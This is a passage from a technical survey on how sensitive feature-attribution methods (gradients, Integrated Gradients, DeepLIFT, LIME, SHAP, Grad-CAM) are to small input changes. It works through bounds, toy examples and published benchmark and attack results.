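The plain gradient changes at the rate $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i \partial x_j$, evaluated only at the input, so a sharp bend there makes it change quickly. Suppose we replace the ReLU in the running example with softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, a smooth function that bends more sharply as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 100$, the gradient at $x = 1$ falls at a rate of 25 per unit of $x$. The Integrated Gradients score rises there at a rate of 0.5, the sum of a slope term of 0.99 and a curvature term of −0.49. Raising $\beta$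 to 1,000 makes the gradient fall ten times as fast, but the score's rate of change stays at 0.5.

For models with a smooth gradient, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove a general limit. If no partial derivative is larger than $M$ in absolute value, the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L$, and feature $i$ has a range of width $R$, then the feature's score is Lipschitz with constant at most

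$$M + \frac{R}{2} L$$

The ½ is the average of $\alpha$ along the path. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) derives a limit of the same form for a one-layer model, with the distance from the baseline to the input in place of $R$.

The plain gradient has a limit of $L$, which is smaller than the limit for Integrated Gradients whenever $R$ is 2 or more, so these limits do not show that Integrated Gradients is less sensitive than the plain gradient. A fairer comparison is with the gradient multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$, which is in the same units as Integrated Gradients. The same argument gives this product a limit of $M + RL$, so averaging along the path halves the curvature term $RL$ and leaves the slope term $M$ unchanged.

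Differences in units also help explain an odd result in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026). The paper compared six methods on six ImageNet models, and Integrated Gradients had the highest raw max-sensitivity on every model. On ResNet101 it scored 0.69, against 0.14 for SmoothGrad. When the paper divided the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input, Integrated Gradients scored 30 and SmoothGrad 102. By this measure, Integrated Gradients was still the most sensitive of the six methods on two models.

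The slope term can make Integrated Gradients more sensitive than the plain gradient, even after rescaling. In a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, but Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature its weight times its value, $w_i x_i$, which changes with the input. DeepLIFT gives the same scores, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) shows that they are also the exact Shapley values. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when a perturbation crosses a boundary between linear pieces. In the running example at $x = 0.5$, a shift of 0.02 changes the Integrated Gradients score by 0.02 but leaves the gradient unchanged. This may be why the plain gradient was the most stable method on the tabular Diamonds data, where small perturbations to the input of a small network would cross few boundaries. Nobody seems to have tested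 this explanation.

In a large image network, almost any perturbation crosses many boundaries, so more changes in the gradient can cancel in the average. Suppose that a perturbation changes the gradient at each point on the path by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, and that the changes in ten equal stretches of the path point in unrelated directions. The changes partly cancel, and the average gradient changes only 18% as much as the gradient at the input.

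Averaging can also cancel the gradient itself. If the gradients in the ten stretches are also unrelated to one another, their average is only 32% as long as a single gradient, so the relative change is 58% of the plain gradient's rather than 18%. This model is crude, but the concern is realistic. Myana and colleagues note that gradients look more like white noise as networks get deeper, and that averaging along the path removes only some of the noise. The measured benefit is also modest. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* and *Playing the Network Backward*, Integrated Gradients was 3% to 27% less sensitive than the plain gradient on ImageNet.

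The number of integration steps also matters, because in a ReLU network the gradient at each step can jump. In the running example, the score should rise from 0.99 to 1 between $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$. With 20 steps, it falls to 0.96 because the last point on the grid has crossed the kink. With 200 steps, it rises to 1.00.

### How DeepLIFT averages slopes

DeepLIFT does its averaging inside the network, one neuron at a time, through the multiplier $\Delta y / \Delta z$ that takes the place of each ReLU's slope. If the neuron's baseline value $z^0$ is positive, the multiplier is

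$$m(z) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{z^0}{z^0 - z} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

In the running example, $z = 1 - x$ and $z^0 = 1$. As $x$ goes from 0.99 to 1.01, $z$ goes from 0.01 to −0.01, and the slope of the ReLU drops from 1 to 0. The multiplier drops only from 1 to 0.990. Multiplying it by $x$ gives scores of 0.99 and 1.

The same thing happens when a neuron switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues discuss a ReLU that responds only when its input exceeds 10. Just above that threshold, at $10 + \epsilon$, the feature's gradient-times-input score jumps from 0 to $10 + \epsilon$, and the neuron's bias, the constant that sets the threshold, gets a score of −10. DeepLIFT gives the feature a score of $\epsilon$, which is how much the output has risen.

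How much smoothing a neuron gets depends on its baseline value $z^0$. The multiplier can change by at most $1/|z^0|$ per unit of $z$, so it changes slowly when $z^0$ is far from the kink at zero. The limit is 100 at $z^0 = 0.01$. There is no limit at $z^0 = 0$, where the multiplier is $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)/z$. This equals the ordinary slope, which is 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$.

### Why a fixed baseline helps

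Both methods compare the input with a fixed baseline. The path in Integrated Gradients therefore always starts at the same point, and DeepLIFT always computes each neuron's ratio using differences from the same reference activations.

This advantage is smaller when the baseline moves with the input, as a blurred copy of the image does. Suppose the baseline in the running example is always 0.02 below the input. At $x = 0.99$ the score is $f(0.99) - f(0.97) = 0.02$. At $x = 1.01$ it is 0.01, and from $x = 1.02$ onward it is 0, so the score falls to zero almost as abruptly as the gradient does.

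A fixed baseline close to the input has a similar problem. With the baseline at 0.98, the score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 between $x = 0.99$ and $x = 1.01$, while with the baseline at 0 it rises by 1%. But moving the baseline farther away does not always help, because the curvature term grows with $x_i - x'_i$ and a longer path can pass through more places where the gradient changes.

A fixed baseline gives no smoothing if a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero. Every neuron then has a baseline value of 0, and Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both equal the gradient times the input. Multiplying the input by $\alpha$ multiplies every neuron's value by $\alpha$, so no ReLU switches on or off along the path, and the average gradient is the gradient at the input.

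### A small change that moves all the credit

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) belongs to this class, since a network can compute it as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The table compares two inputs that are 0.014 apart and have the same output, 1.01.

| Input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | (0, 1.01) | (0, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.51) |
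| (1.01, 1) | (1.01, 0) | (1.01, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) |

On the path to (1, 1.01), $x_2$ is always larger than $x_1$, so the gradient is (0, 1) the whole way and $x_2$ gets all the credit. On the path to (1.01, 1), $x_1$ is always larger and gets all the credit. The attribution changes by 1.43, about 100 times as much as the input, and it would change by nearly as much if the inputs were closer together. Completeness holds in both rows but doesn't prevent this change, because it constrains only the sum of the attributions, which is 1.01 in both.

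DeepLIFT's multiplier for the ReLU is 0 at the first input and 1 at the second. At the second input, $x_1$ gets an attribution of $1 \times 1.01$, and $x_2$ gets 0 because its two paths to the output have multipliers 1 and −1, which cancel.

Averaging fails here because the kink lies along the line $x_1 = x_2$, which passes through the baseline. In the running example, the path crosses the kink at a single point. Here it runs alongside the kink, so a tiny change in the input can move the entire path to the other side. At exactly (1, 1), the path lies on the kink, where the gradient does not exist, so which feature gets the credit depends on the slope the software assigns to a ReLU at 0. For networks with kinks, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves completeness assuming, among other conditions, that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

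Shapley values barely change because they use different paths from Integrated Gradients. As *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) describes, Integrated Gradients corresponds to the straight diagonal of the box between baseline and input, while the Shapley value averages over all paths along the box's edges. Raising $x_1$ to 1 and then $x_2$ to 1.01 gives 1 to $x_1$ and 0.01 to $x_2$, while raising $x_2$ first gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1.01 to $x_2$. The average is (0.50, 0.51).

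Moving the baseline off the kink restores the smoothing. With the baseline at (0, 0.5), Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT give attributions of (0, 0.51) at the first input and (0.02, 0.49) at the second.

Lundstrom and colleagues use a similar function, $|x_1 - x_2|$, to prove that Integrated Gradients can fail to be Lipschitz for networks with ReLU or max operations. The score of $x_1$ jumps between −1 and 1 when the input crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ at (1, 1), although the output stays close to 0. Real networks have biases, so a path that runs along a kink for its whole length should be rare. Paths that run close to a kink for part of their length are probably much more common, and they would give large but finite changes.

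### Worst-case changes to images

A search can find such places in ordinary image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, had classified correctly. They looked for perturbations that change the attribution as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients with 100 steps, and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule.

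Their search takes up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the difference between the attributions. One version is meant to lower the ranks of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, another to move the map's centre of mass, and a third to concentrate the scores in a chosen region. A ReLU network's gradient is piecewise constant, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. They therefore replaced the ReLUs with softplus during the search, then tested the resulting images on the original network.

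No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In a photograph of a trailer truck, these changes moved the focus of all three maps from the truck to a cloud above it. The searches were far more effective than random noise, but even when every pixel value moved up or down by 8 at random, fewer than 300 of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for all three methods.

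Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. This result is consistent with the benchmarks in which Integrated Gradients is a little less sensitive than DeepLIFT.

The overlap figures may exaggerate how different the maps look. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues point out that top-$k$ overlap counts a pixel as lost even if its high score has only moved to a neighboring pixel. They attacked Integrated Gradients on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and found an overlap of about 40% for the top 100 pixels. When they also counted matches with adjacent pixels, the overlap rose above 90%.

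But some of that rise is automatic. In a 784-pixel MNIST image, 100 randomly scattered pixels and their neighbours cover about 70% of the image. The effect is smaller for the top pixels because they tend to cluster on the digit, but 90% on this measure is still much less impressive than it sounds. Small shifts also cannot explain a map that moves from a truck to a cloud.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the attribution match a map of their choice. Given a target map $h^t$, they searched for a perturbed image $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ that minimises

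$$\|h(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|g(x_{\mathrm{adv}}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the attribution method, $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the search penalises changes in the output. They could give a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat, and in one case the map displayed a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

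The attack worked on all six methods tested, which included Integrated Gradients but not DeepLIFT. The tests used VGG-16 and 100 images per method. Every image kept its predicted class, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001. Completeness offers little protection against this kind of attack, because it fixes only the sum of the 150,528 attribution scores.

### The link to curvature

Both groups trace the problem to the curvature of the model. Ghorbani and colleagues approximate the change in the gradient under a small perturbation $\delta$ as $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives. For a one-layer model $S = g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is now a nonlinear function of one variable, every score changes by the same proportion:

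$$\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}\; w \cdot \delta$$

The number of features matters because of the factor $w \cdot \delta$. Suppose there are 150,528 weights of equal size with $\|w\|_2 = 1$, and each feature moves by $\epsilon$. If the directions are random, $w \cdot \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size. If every feature moves in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up to $388\epsilon$. A random search is very unlikely to find that combination.

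In this one-layer model, the perturbation that changes the attribution most also changes the prediction most. In deeper networks, the two perturbations differ. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changed the attribution most was roughly perpendicular to the direction that changed the prediction most, so a perturbation can change one and leave the other almost unchanged.

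Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same problem geometrically. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short step along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must be strongly curved. They prove this for a softplus network whose gradient never gets too close to zero in the region. If $n(x)$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, then for two points $p$ and $q$ on the surface

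$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q) \le \beta\, C\; d(p, q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface nearby, $d(p, q)$ is the distance between $p$ and $q$ along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The limit grows with $\beta$, so it becomes useless as softplus approaches ReLU. The distance along a folded surface can also be much longer than the straight line between the points, so two almost identical images may be far apart along the surface.

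The theorem covers only the gradient, but the derivative of Integrated Gradients also has a curvature term. To exploit that term, an attacker needs large second derivatives along much of the path, not only at the input. That may be why Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

### Smoother models

If curvature is the cause, training a model to have less of it should make its attributions more stable. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines three ways to reduce curvature: replacing ReLU with softplus, penalizing large weights, and penalizing the Hessian during training. With all three, the gradient maps stayed approximately constant under small perturbations that greatly changed an ordinary network's maps. The paper also extends the theory to perturbations that change the output slightly.

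Adversarial training is a more common way to make a model less sensitive. At each step, it searches for the small perturbation that most increases the model's error and trains on the perturbed example. Bhusal and colleagues tested it on three image datasets, including ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also tried adding a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps. The table gives each model's accuracy on unperturbed images and the relative output stability (lower is more stable) of two attribution methods.

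| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 11.03 | 7.26 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 13.12 | 9.19 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.3% | 11.77 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.33 | 4.25 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 2.55 | 4.48 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 2.54 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 2.74 | 5.56 |
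| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 2.88 | 5.60 |
| | Adversarial with blurring | 66.6% | 2.77 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made attribution maps more similar under Gaussian noise, measured by structural similarity, and blurring increased the similarity further. Relative output stability got worse with adversarial training in every case, and blurring only partly reversed this. The two results may conflict partly because relative output stability divides the change in the attribution by the change in the model's raw class scores. Adversarial training is designed to make those scores change less, so the measure can get worse even if the attribution changes no more than before.

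In the table, Integrated Gradients also does worse than the plain gradient on two of the three datasets. Its sparser maps alone don't explain this. Relative measures do penalise scores near zero, but the maps are also sparser on Fashion-MNIST, where Integrated Gradients does better.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the two easier datasets and by more than 25 on ImageNette. It also may not make attributions more robust on harder problems, since Kamath and colleagues found that it did so on small datasets but not on larger ones.

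Many recent image models use smooth activation functions for reasons unrelated to attribution. Myana and colleagues note that these models satisfy the smoothness conditions that ReLU networks violate at their kinks. But the gradient of a smooth function can still change quickly, and their measurements show no obvious benefit from smoothness. Under their relative measure, Integrated Gradients scored between 19 and 134 on the four models with smooth activations and 30 on ResNet101, which uses ReLU. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the activation function. *Playing the Network Backward* still counts fragility under perturbation among the main criticisms of attribution maps, and argues that it matters more now that researchers use attributions to correct and steer models as well as to inspect them.

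## What sensitivity remains in LIME and SHAP without sampling noise

With unlimited samples, LIME, KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP would return the exact attributions they estimate, without variation between random seeds, but these attributions would still depend on the input. They change slowly with the input when the method averages the model over a wide region, but they can jump when it sorts values into bins, redraws superpixels or keeps only a few features. Some of these jumps occur even if the model is linear.

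### Wide neighbourhoods

Take the one-feature linear fit from the section on sampling noise, which draws its points from a normal distribution around the input. In the running example, its target slope is the probability that a point falls below the kink at 1, which depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the points:

| $\sigma$ | Slope at $x = 0.99$ | Slope at $x = 1.01$ | Change | Slope at $x = 2$ |
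|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.977 | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.579 | 0.421 | 0.159 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 0.309 |

The fitted slope changes almost as abruptly as the plain gradient when the neighbourhood is narrow, and hardly changes when it is wide, but a wide fit describes a larger part of the model. The model is flat at $x = 2$, for example, yet the widest fit gives a slope of 0.309 there because many of its points land on the rising part.

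As mentioned earlier, SmoothGrad has the same target if it uses the same distribution. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove this for C-LIME, which drops LIME's bins, its distance weights and its limit on the number of features. With unlimited points $a$ drawn around $x$, the fitted slope for feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$, the usual regression formula. The normal density $p$ satisfies $\partial p/\partial a_i = -(a_i - x_i)\,p/\sigma^2$, so integration by parts gives

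$$\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a)) = \int (a_i - x_i)\, f\, p\; da = -\sigma^2 \int f\, \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\, da = \sigma^2 \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\, p\; da$$

Dividing by $\sigma^2$ leaves the average gradient, which is what SmoothGrad estimates. The argument works for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous, but not for a random forest. A forest's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and SmoothGrad returns zero, while C-LIME can still return a nonzero slope.

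Agarwal and colleagues also bound how fast this shared target can change. If the gradient's length is at most $G$, they give a Lipschitz constant of $G/(2\sigma)$. That constant is too small. For $|x|$, where $G = 1$, it would be $0.5/\sigma$, but the smoothed slope changes at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$ at zero. The proof is off by a factor of 2 because it replaces the integral of the absolute difference between two densities with their total variation distance, which is half that integral. The corrected bound is $G/\sigma$, so doubling $\sigma$ still halves it. It doesn't depend on the number of features, and it holds for ReLU networks, whose plain gradient has no finite Lipschitz constant.

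Experiments have not clearly shown that a wider neighbourhood reduces sensitivity. Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks and found that both methods reached low sensitivity with fewer samples when the neighbourhood was narrower. Those networks used a smooth activation function, so they were probably close to linear over short distances. The fit would then have little sampling noise, and there would be few sharp bends for a wider neighbourhood to average out.

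Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, tested three widths for a method that scores each feature by how much fixing its value reduces the variance of nearby outputs. The narrowest ranked best on max-sensitivity and the widest ranked worst, but there was no such trend on the Lipschitz estimate.

KernelSHAP's neighbourhood spans its background data. Gajewski and colleagues simulated three groups of patients and changed the outcome formula for one group. SHAP's scores for a patient in another group changed, one of them from positive to negative, although the model behaved the same way near that patient. LIME's scores stayed about the same.

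Patel's test with shared random draws, which replaced exact ages with age-group midpoints, gives some evidence on how the two targets compare. In all six groupings, age's share of the total attribution changed 3 to 14 times as much for KernelSHAP as for LIME. Patel suggests that this is partly because LIME's straight line, fitted across several age groups, averages over the steps between them, and partly because KernelSHAP's scores must add up to the change in the model's output, while LIME's intercept can absorb part of that change. The replacement also changed the ages in KernelSHAP's background data, so the test did not change only the input.

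### Limits for methods that remove features

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, derive limits for methods that remove sets of features and compare the outputs. Let $L$ be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Suppose the method replaces removed features with fixed baseline values. If it removes the same features from two inputs $x$ and $y$, the results differ only in the features it kept, so their outputs differ by at most $L\|y - x\|$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that amount. Combining $d$ scores gives

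$$\|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\| \le 2\sqrt{d}\; L\, \|y - x\|$$

The same limit holds for removing one feature at a time, and for averaging over background rows that don't depend on the input.

This limit depends on how steep the model is, not on how sharply it bends. A ReLU network has a finite $L$ despite its kinks, so its exact Shapley values cannot jump. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, where $L = 1$, the exact Shapley values can change by at most 0.04 between two inputs 0.014 apart. They changed by 0.014, while Integrated Gradients changed by 1.43.

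Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are conservative. For a linear model with 12 equal weights, the limit is 24 times the largest change that can occur. The limit also has to account for the model's steepest slope over all inputs, including those unlike the training data. LIME creates many such inputs by greying out superpixels, which produces images that *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) calls unrealistic. A classifier that is smooth on ordinary photographs but steep on half-grey ones could therefore have unstable LIME scores.

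One remedy is to fill the gaps with plausible values, drawn from the distribution of the missing features given the ones that remain. This adds a new source of sensitivity, because a change in the input now also changes the filling. In the formula, $L$ becomes $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the missing features can change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with correlation $\rho > 0$, Lin and colleagues' formula gives

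$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This is 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.9 and 5.0 at 0.99. In their test with a logistic regression, plausible filling made the attributions more sensitive, and more so at higher correlations. But the changes stayed finite even at a correlation of 1, where the formula gives no limit.

A smoother model should give more stable attributions however the method fills in removed features. Lin and colleagues tested this by training networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, they evaluated all 2,048 feature subsets, which eliminated the noise from sampling subsets. Stronger weight decay made the Shapley values change less when the input changed.

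Their CIFAR-10 results are less convincing, because they estimated the Shapley values from 10,000 random subsets. The measured change in these values was about 0.1 whether the perturbation had length 0.1 or 2. For occlusion, which they computed exactly, the change grew about twentyfold over the same range. The change in the Shapley values was therefore probably mostly seed noise.

GradientSHAP doesn't remove features, so these limits don't apply to it. With a single baseline, its target is Integrated Gradients, including any jumps. Several baselines can smooth out the jumps, because the paths are unlikely to all run along the same kink. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with the two baselines (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0), the target is (0.245, 0.265) at the input (1, 1.01) and (0.265, 0.245) at (1.01, 1). The target changes by 0.03 between these inputs, compared with 1.43 for the single baseline (0, 0).

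### Bins in tabular LIME

LIME's default version for tabular data does not keep the input's exact values, so the limit for removal methods doesn't cover it either. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) describe this version's steps for continuous features and derive its target.

1. Split each feature's range into four bins, with a quarter of the training data in each.
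2. For every perturbed row, choose a bin at random for each feature and draw a value from inside it.
3. Mark a feature 1 if its value is in the same bin as the input's value, and 0 if it is not.
4. Fit a linear model to these marks, giving less weight to rows with more zeros.

The input affects the result only through the bins its values fall in. Two inputs whose values fall in the same bins have the same target attribution, however much the model's output differs between them. If one value crosses a bin edge, that feature's mark changes from 1 to 0 in the rows drawn from the old bin and from 0 to 1 in the rows drawn from the new one. Garreau and von Luxburg note in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that an input at the edge of a bin can change how LIME encodes the perturbed rows.

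For a linear model, they show that a feature with weight $w$ gets the score

$$\frac{w}{p - 1} \sum_{b=1}^{p} (\mu_{b^*} - \mu_b)$$

where $p$ is the number of bins, $\mu_b$ is the average value LIME draws in bin $b$, and $b^*$ is the input's bin. It follows that moving into the next bin changes the score by $w\,p/(p-1)$ times the gap between the two averages. Take $f(x) = x$, with training data spread evenly from 0 to 4. The bin averages are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5.

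| $x$ | Tabular LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | −0.67 | −0.99 |
| 1.99 | −0.67 | −0.01 |
| 2.01 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 2.99 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

LIME's score stays the same from 1.01 to 1.99 and changes sign between 1.99 and 2.01. KernelSHAP's score is $x - 2$, the difference from the average, so it has no jumps.

Binning features can make average and maximum sensitivity disagree. Suppose an input has 12 independent features and a perturbation moves each by up to one percentile of the training data. A random perturbation moves at least one feature across a bin edge only about 17% of the time. But about 52% of inputs have at least one feature close enough to an edge to cross it, so a thorough search for the worst change would find a jump in the attributions for those inputs.

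The distance weights do little to keep the fit local. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that binning before sampling makes the perturbed rows resemble a global neighbourhood, and that the weights counterbalance this. But with LIME's default kernel width, a row that differs from the input in every bin still has a weight of $e^{-2/3} \approx 0.51$, against 1 for a row that matches in every bin, regardless of the number of features.

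More bins make each jump smaller but add edges. In the example, ten bins reduce the jump from 1.33 to 0.44. Users can also switch binning off, as Patel did for the main comparison.

Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that bin edges could explain the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found. That may be right for the tabular data in that study, but not for MNIST, because image LIME has no bins. The explanation also does not apply to benchmarks that run Captum's LIME, which masks features instead of binning them.

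### Redrawn superpixels and dropped features

Image LIME has a similar problem if the software recomputes the superpixels for each perturbed image. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that noise can greatly change how superpixels form, and therefore which areas LIME marks as relevant. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) compared segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the selected areas varied strongly with the algorithm. They did not perturb the images, so their result shows that superpixel boundaries matter, but not how far a little noise would move them.

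Even small shifts in superpixel boundaries could have a large effect. If a 224-by-224 image is divided into about 80 squares, each 25 pixels wide, shifting the whole grid by one pixel horizontally and vertically moves about 8% of the pixels to a different square. If the squares' scores are unrelated and average zero, the attribution map changes by about 40% of its Euclidean norm, even if every square keeps its score. Computing the superpixels once, from the original image, removes this effect.

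Sparse feature selection can make attributions jump for any kind of data. Suppose LIME is limited to one feature, and a tiny change in the input moves two coefficients from (0.505, 0.500) to (0.500, 0.505). Without selection, the attribution changes by a Euclidean distance of 0.007. With selection, it goes from (0.505, 0) to (0, 0.505), a distance of 0.71. More samples cannot prevent this, because the two coefficients are nearly equal even without sampling noise.

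Shrinking the coefficients doesn't have this effect. Agarwal and colleagues show that a ridge penalty of strength $\lambda$, which penalises large coefficients, multiplies every C-LIME coefficient by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \lambda)$, so a smooth target stays smooth. Published benchmarks do not seem to have measured how often features swap. Patel avoided the issue by keeping all 12 features.

### Coarse maps

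Grouping pixels can make LIME much more stable if the superpixels stay fixed. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) found that for smooth models, the score LIME would give a superpixel without sampling noise resembles the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores inside it. If a perturbation raises some of those scores and lowers others, the changes partly cancel in the sum.

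Grouping pixels reduces the relative change only if the scores cancel less than the changes do when summed. Suppose each pixel's score is a shared value $m$ plus independent detail with standard deviation 1, and the perturbation adds independent changes with the same standard deviation. The relative change is about $1/\sqrt{m^2 + 1}$ for single pixels and $1/\sqrt{k m^2 + 1}$ for sums over $k$ pixels. With $m = 0.2$ and $k = 600$, grouping reduces the change from 98% to 20%. With $m = 0$, the change is 100% with or without grouping.

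Grad-CAM's map is coarser still. A 7-by-7 map has 49 values for the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image, and enlarging it gives nearby pixels similar scores. This is consistent with Grad-CAM ranking first in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's tests. In *Playing the Network Backward*, the variant Grad-CAM++ had a max-sensitivity of 0.314 on VGG-16, close to the best result of 0.278.

However, coarseness cannot be the whole explanation. LIME's maps had about 80 free values in that study, not many more than Grad-CAM's, but its max-sensitivity on VGG-16 was 0.848. Grad-CAM also works from a late layer, whose values may change less under noise than the pixels do, and its enlarged map has no sharp boundaries.

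Some detailed maps are also very stable. On the vision transformer, SmoothGrad was less sensitive than KernelSHAP even though it gives every pixel a separate score. LRP-γ was even less sensitive, with a max-sensitivity of 0.300. It passes the output back through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution, giving extra weight to positive contributions.

### Why LIME is more stable in some benchmarks

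Grouping pixels into superpixels is probably a large part of why LIME was less sensitive than Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT in *Playing the Network Backward*. KernelSHAP, which uses the same superpixels but weights its masks differently, was also less sensitive than both.

LIME also tends to do worse where there are few features to group, and it came last on the tabular Diamonds data. Gajewski and colleagues compared eight configurations of LIME, KernelSHAP and their own method on two tabular datasets and on digit images of only 64 pixels. The three LIME configurations ranked last on max-sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate, but near the top on relative input stability. Seed noise could also have contributed to the poor ranks, and the comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT.

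Other image results show that grouping pixels does not guarantee stability. LIME came 16th of 17 on max-sensitivity in Klein and colleagues' benchmark and last of four methods in Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's. Redrawn superpixels or small sampling budgets could outweigh the benefit of grouping, and a different measure might not show it.

A direct test would give all the methods the same features. Researchers could compute the superpixels once from each original photograph, add up the Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT scores inside each superpixel, and assign that total to every pixel in it. They could then compare the sensitivity of these maps with LIME's, using shared random draws and many samples for LIME. They would need to add the scores before taking absolute values so that positive and negative changes can cancel.

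If the grouped Integrated Gradients maps are at least as stable as LIME's, grouping is enough to explain LIME's advantage. If LIME is still clearly more stable, averaging over masked images must also contribute. Repeating the test with 20, 80 and 320 superpixels, and with noise from 0.02 to 0.2, would show whether the advantage shrinks as the superpixels get smaller and whether it depends on the amount of noise. Recomputing the superpixels for every noisy copy would measure how much stability LIME loses when their boundaries move.

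## Whether a good explanation should be stable

A benchmark that ranks methods by max-sensitivity treats every change in an attribution as a defect. The usual justification is an argument in four steps:

1. The two inputs are nearly the same.
2. The model's outputs for them are nearly the same.
3. So the model has nearly the same reasons for both outputs.
4. So a faithful attribution gives both inputs nearly the same scores.

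In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) observe that many tests of faithfulness implicitly assume that when a model gives similar outputs for two inputs, it does so for similar reasons. They call this the Prediction Assumption. If it is true, any method that explains two such inputs differently is unfaithful. They describe the assumption because researchers rely on it, and leave the debate about its merits to later work.

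### What counts as nearly the same

Researchers usually judge the similarity of inputs by eye or by distance, but a model can respond very differently to inputs that look alike. When *Rethinking Robustness* added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to every value in an image, the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

It is just as hard to define when two outputs are similar. Many studies check only that the predicted class stays the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) that with two classes, even a model that reasoned at random would repeat its answer half the time.

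Ju and colleagues also measured how far a model's reasons can shift while its answer stays the same. To observe the reasons without using an attribution method, they built a classifier in two parts. One part selects about 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the other predicts the sentiment from those words alone. They replaced 10% of the words in each sentence with near-synonyms, searching for versions that kept the predicted sentiment but changed the selection. For 31.8% of the sentences, they found a version in which the model selected none of the words it had used before, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced 20% of the words, they found such a version for 50.5% of the sentences.

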